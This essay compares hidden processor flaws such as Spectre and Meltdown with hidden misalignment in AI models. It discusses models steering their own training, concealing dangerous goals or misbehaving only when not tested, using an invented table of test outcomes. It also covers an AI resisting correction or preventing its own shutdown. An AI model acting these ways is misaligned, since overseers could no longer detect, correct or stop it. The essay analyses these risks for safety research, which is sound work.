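The best reply is that training would remove a hidden goal before it could protect itself. Farah quotes an essay on why a model would find it hard to manipulate its own training. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the training error, then adjusts all the weights together. A hidden goal can't shield the weights that produce it, and having performed well earlier doesn't help, because gradient descent doesn't give credit for past performance. A threat, such as making the whole model fail if a certain weight is altered, wouldn't work either, because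 gradient descent responds only to the effects of tiny changes and would alter the weight anyway.

Farah admits that this applies fully only when the training data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train agents, a model's outputs affect what it is trained on next, so the model could in principle steer its own training.

The argument has another limit, which applies even to fixed data. Gradient descent removes a habit only if the habit makes the training score worse. Suppose the software adviser earns a score of 1 for recommending either of two equally good products and, with probability *p*, picks the one that gives AI systems more data. Its average score is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1, which is 1 whatever *p* is, so training on such cases creates no pressure to correct the bias.

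Another forum user, David Xu, expected any gap between the intended goal and the learned one to grow as models become more capable, unless something corrects it. Farah expected gradient descent to correct it. The example suggests that Farah is right about gaps that lower the training score, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to correct other gaps.

### How narrow a target is hidden misalignment?

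A model that deliberately hides a dangerous goal must combine several unlikely traits. It must have a goal its developers didn't intend, keep any sign of that goal out of its test answers and written reasoning, and still act on the goal when that would do real damage. Developers don't train models to have this combination, and a model can be misaligned in many simpler ways that people would notice. By contrast, any chip that passed on forbidden data had the Meltdown flaw.

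This is a good argument for a low starting estimate, but testing increases the share of the remaining misaligned models that hide their misalignment. In an invented example, 1,000 of every 10,000 new models are misaligned, and only 10 of those hide it. Tests catch 99% of the openly misaligned models and none of the hidden ones. The developer can discard the models that fail or train them further until they pass. Further training repairs 95% of them and teaches the other 5% to misbehave only when they aren't being tested.

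| | Before testing | After discarding failures | After retraining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly misaligned models | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| Models with hidden misalignment | 10 | 10 | 59 |
| Sound models | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,931 |
| Chance that a model is misaligned | 10% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Hidden share of the misaligned models | 1% | 50% | 86% |

Testing makes misalignment much rarer in both cases, which supports the optimists. But hidden misalignment grows from a tiny share of all misalignment to half or more of what remains, because the tests miss it. The last column also shows that how rare hidden misalignment was at the start matters less if developers train against their own tests. The experiment with poisoned recipes suggests that this can happen, since mixing in good examples left a model that gave bad advice mainly about the sea.

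The narrowness argument also applies only to deliberate hiding. The software adviser's bias can go unnoticed without any plan to deceive, because nobody scores how it chooses between equally good options. Training could more easily produce this kind of bias by accident, though the bias would probably do less damage than a model that schemes.

### Warnings without a demonstration

Computer security has a rule that nobody should get credit for reporting a flaw without demonstrating it. A commenter on *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI* wanted to apply the rule to AI. He thought people who believe in a danger without an example have almost certainly picked one possibility out of many and given it more attention than it deserves.

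Someone defending the rule in the same discussion contrasted Meltdown with Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in one row of memory cells by repeatedly reading the row next to it. The commenter said people didn't panic about Rowhammer because the demonstrations were difficult and tended to disrupt the machine, but took Meltdown seriously because it was released with code that read another program's passwords.

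This is a fair account of how people reacted in 2018, but following the rule in July 2017, when Fogh tried and failed to demonstrate Meltdown, would have led to the wrong conclusion. Another commenter described the rule as a norm for deciding who deserves credit, which seems right. It limits false alarms in a field, but a product can still be unsafe when nobody has demonstrated a flaw in it.

Security experts don't always wait for a working attack before they act. A participant mentioned that cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on protecting codes against quantum computers, when the best demonstration had factored 15 into 3 and 5. Another quoted a notice in which Firefox's developers presumed that attackers could exploit certain crashes "with enough effort", although nobody had done so. The reply was that the developers can presume this because attackers have turned tens of thousands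 of similar errors into working attacks. AI researchers have no comparable record, and often don't agree on what the real problems are.

One commenter separated two situations that the rule treats alike. Somebody who claims that a program has a particular flaw can reasonably be asked for proof, but if somebody claims to be 99.99999% sure that a program has no serious flaws, a critic can doubt it without being able to name one. The post had at first given about the same figure for the chance that AI will turn out friendly.

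The rule therefore favours doubting specific claims, such as that a certain model is secretly planning to escape, but it doesn't count against the more modest claim that existing tests miss some kinds of misalignment. AI researchers have also produced demonstrations since 2023, including of emergent misalignment, although mostly in models they had trained to show the behaviour.

Demonstrations are harder to interpret in AI than in security. A working attack such as Meltdown can settle within hours whether a processor flaw is real. Pope describes an AI question that stayed unsettled for years. Some researchers feared that gradient descent could produce self-reinforcing patterns that take over the search for good weights, and someone built an artificial 16-dimensional case in which this happened. About two and a half years later, someone else tried it with 1,000 dimensions and got very different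 results, which weakly suggested that larger networks have less of the problem. Real networks have far more than 1,000 weights, so people still disagreed about what either result meant. It is therefore harder to prove that a problem in AI is real, and a test that finds no problem is less reassuring.

### The flaws that nobody remembers

People discuss Spectre because the flaw was real. If an engineer in 2005 had worried about some other part of the processor and turned out to be wrong, nobody would write about it now. A participant in the LessWrong debate quoted a complaint from the security industry that this gives experts a reason to list everything that could go wrong. An expert who warns of a danger that never appears loses nothing, because people forget the warning within a few years, while an expert who happens to be right gets credit for great foresight.

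Canella and colleagues recorded both their successes and their failures, which is rare. Two or three of their eight suspicions about new forms of Meltdown proved right, counting the leak that other researchers found later. Their suspicions were unusually well founded because they already knew how Meltdown worked. The share that prove right is presumably much lower for fears with less evidence behind them.

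But selection can also make hidden flaws look too rare, because a product with a serious flaw that nobody has found is counted as a success, as Intel's processors were until 2017. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from memorable cases, which make hidden flaws look too common. The sceptics are therefore right to object when someone uses Spectre to estimate how likely a hidden flaw is in AI.

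### Designed chips and trained models

Engineers at Intel designed the circuits that handled a forbidden read, so somebody at the company could have looked up what those circuits did. Developers of an AI model choose the data and the training method, but nobody designs the weights that result, and they come without an explanation of what they do. This should make an unknown flaw more likely in a model and harder to find.

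Optimists answer that a model is easier to inspect. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whom Farah quotes, calls neural networks white boxes because developers can see and change everything inside them, which they can't do with people or animals. Developers don't need to work out which weights to change, since gradient descent does that. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that this sounded to him like a black box with a button marked with the name of the training method. He would call a model a white box if he could ask why it gave one answer rather than another and always get a reasonable explanation. He later suggested dropping both terms, because everyone could agree that developers can see the weights and that explaining a single answer might take decades of work.

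Belrose's point is somewhat persuasive when AI models are compared with processors. Horn had to work out how an Intel branch predictor worked by experimenting from the outside. A researcher who has a model's weights can copy the model, change one part, and run it again on the same question. But researchers outside the companies that build the leading models often don't have the weights, so they are in much the same position as Horn.

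Good documentation also did less to expose the processor flaws than one might expect. Intel's designers had full access to their own plans for over twenty years but didn't ask whether a program could learn a value it was forbidden to read. Overall, the difference is still a reason to worry more about AI models, because an engineer who asked that question could have followed the value from one circuit to the next, while someone who asks the right question about a model may still be unable to read the answer from its weights.

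### Less time to look

Security researchers had two decades to study Intel's out-of-order processors, whose main features changed slowly. Even after Spectre became public, researchers found some leaks only when the chips had been on sale for years. AI companies now replace their leading models within months. If flaws in AI models took as long to find, a company would often have retired a model before anyone found its flaw.

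Whether the rapid turnover of AI models is bad depends on where a flaw comes from. If it comes from one training run, it affects only that model's users and disappears when the company retires the model. If it comes from the way everyone trains models, it will probably be in the next one too, and researchers can keep studying it. Most known cases are of the second kind. Adversarial examples and subliminal learning, for instance, both appeared in several kinds of model. Much of what researchers learn about one model therefore applies to others, which makes the rapid turnover less alarming.

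The problem is more serious for flaws that only appear when models reach a certain level of ability. Sibert and colleagues studied Intel's chips carefully, but they could not have found Meltdown because their study came just before Intel's first out-of-order processor. A thorough study of today's models could go out of date in the same way, perhaps before it was finished, because models are changing so quickly.

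### Time to repair

Manufacturers had seven months to prepare for the announcement of Spectre and Meltdown. They could use that time because the flaws did not change while engineers worked on them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers of advanced AI may not have this advantage. In their view, developers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to resist correction, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to resist, with no second attempt if they fail.

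Barnett and colleagues doubt that the boundary will be so sharp. Between a powerless system and one that could conquer the world, they expect a long series of systems that can resist control in some situations and not in others. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't take over the world either. Developers could see and correct problems in the intermediate systems, as they have done with language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing each model and fixing its problems in later versions.

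Engineers made cars and aircraft safer gradually, by fixing problems as they found them, and this is a strong reply to the claim that nothing can be learned in advance. But developers can fix only the problems they see. Intel corrected many bugs over successive generations of processors without noticing Meltdown. A gradual approach gives people more chances to discover a hidden flaw, but it doesn't ensure that they will find it before it becomes dangerous.

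Ordinary repairs are easier for AI companies than they were for Intel. Intel couldn't rewire the chips in people's computers, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the same day. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the weights, because people keep their copies, or if the model can prevent the shutdown. Discovering a flaw late might therefore do less harm with AI than it did with processors, unless the developer had already lost control of the model.
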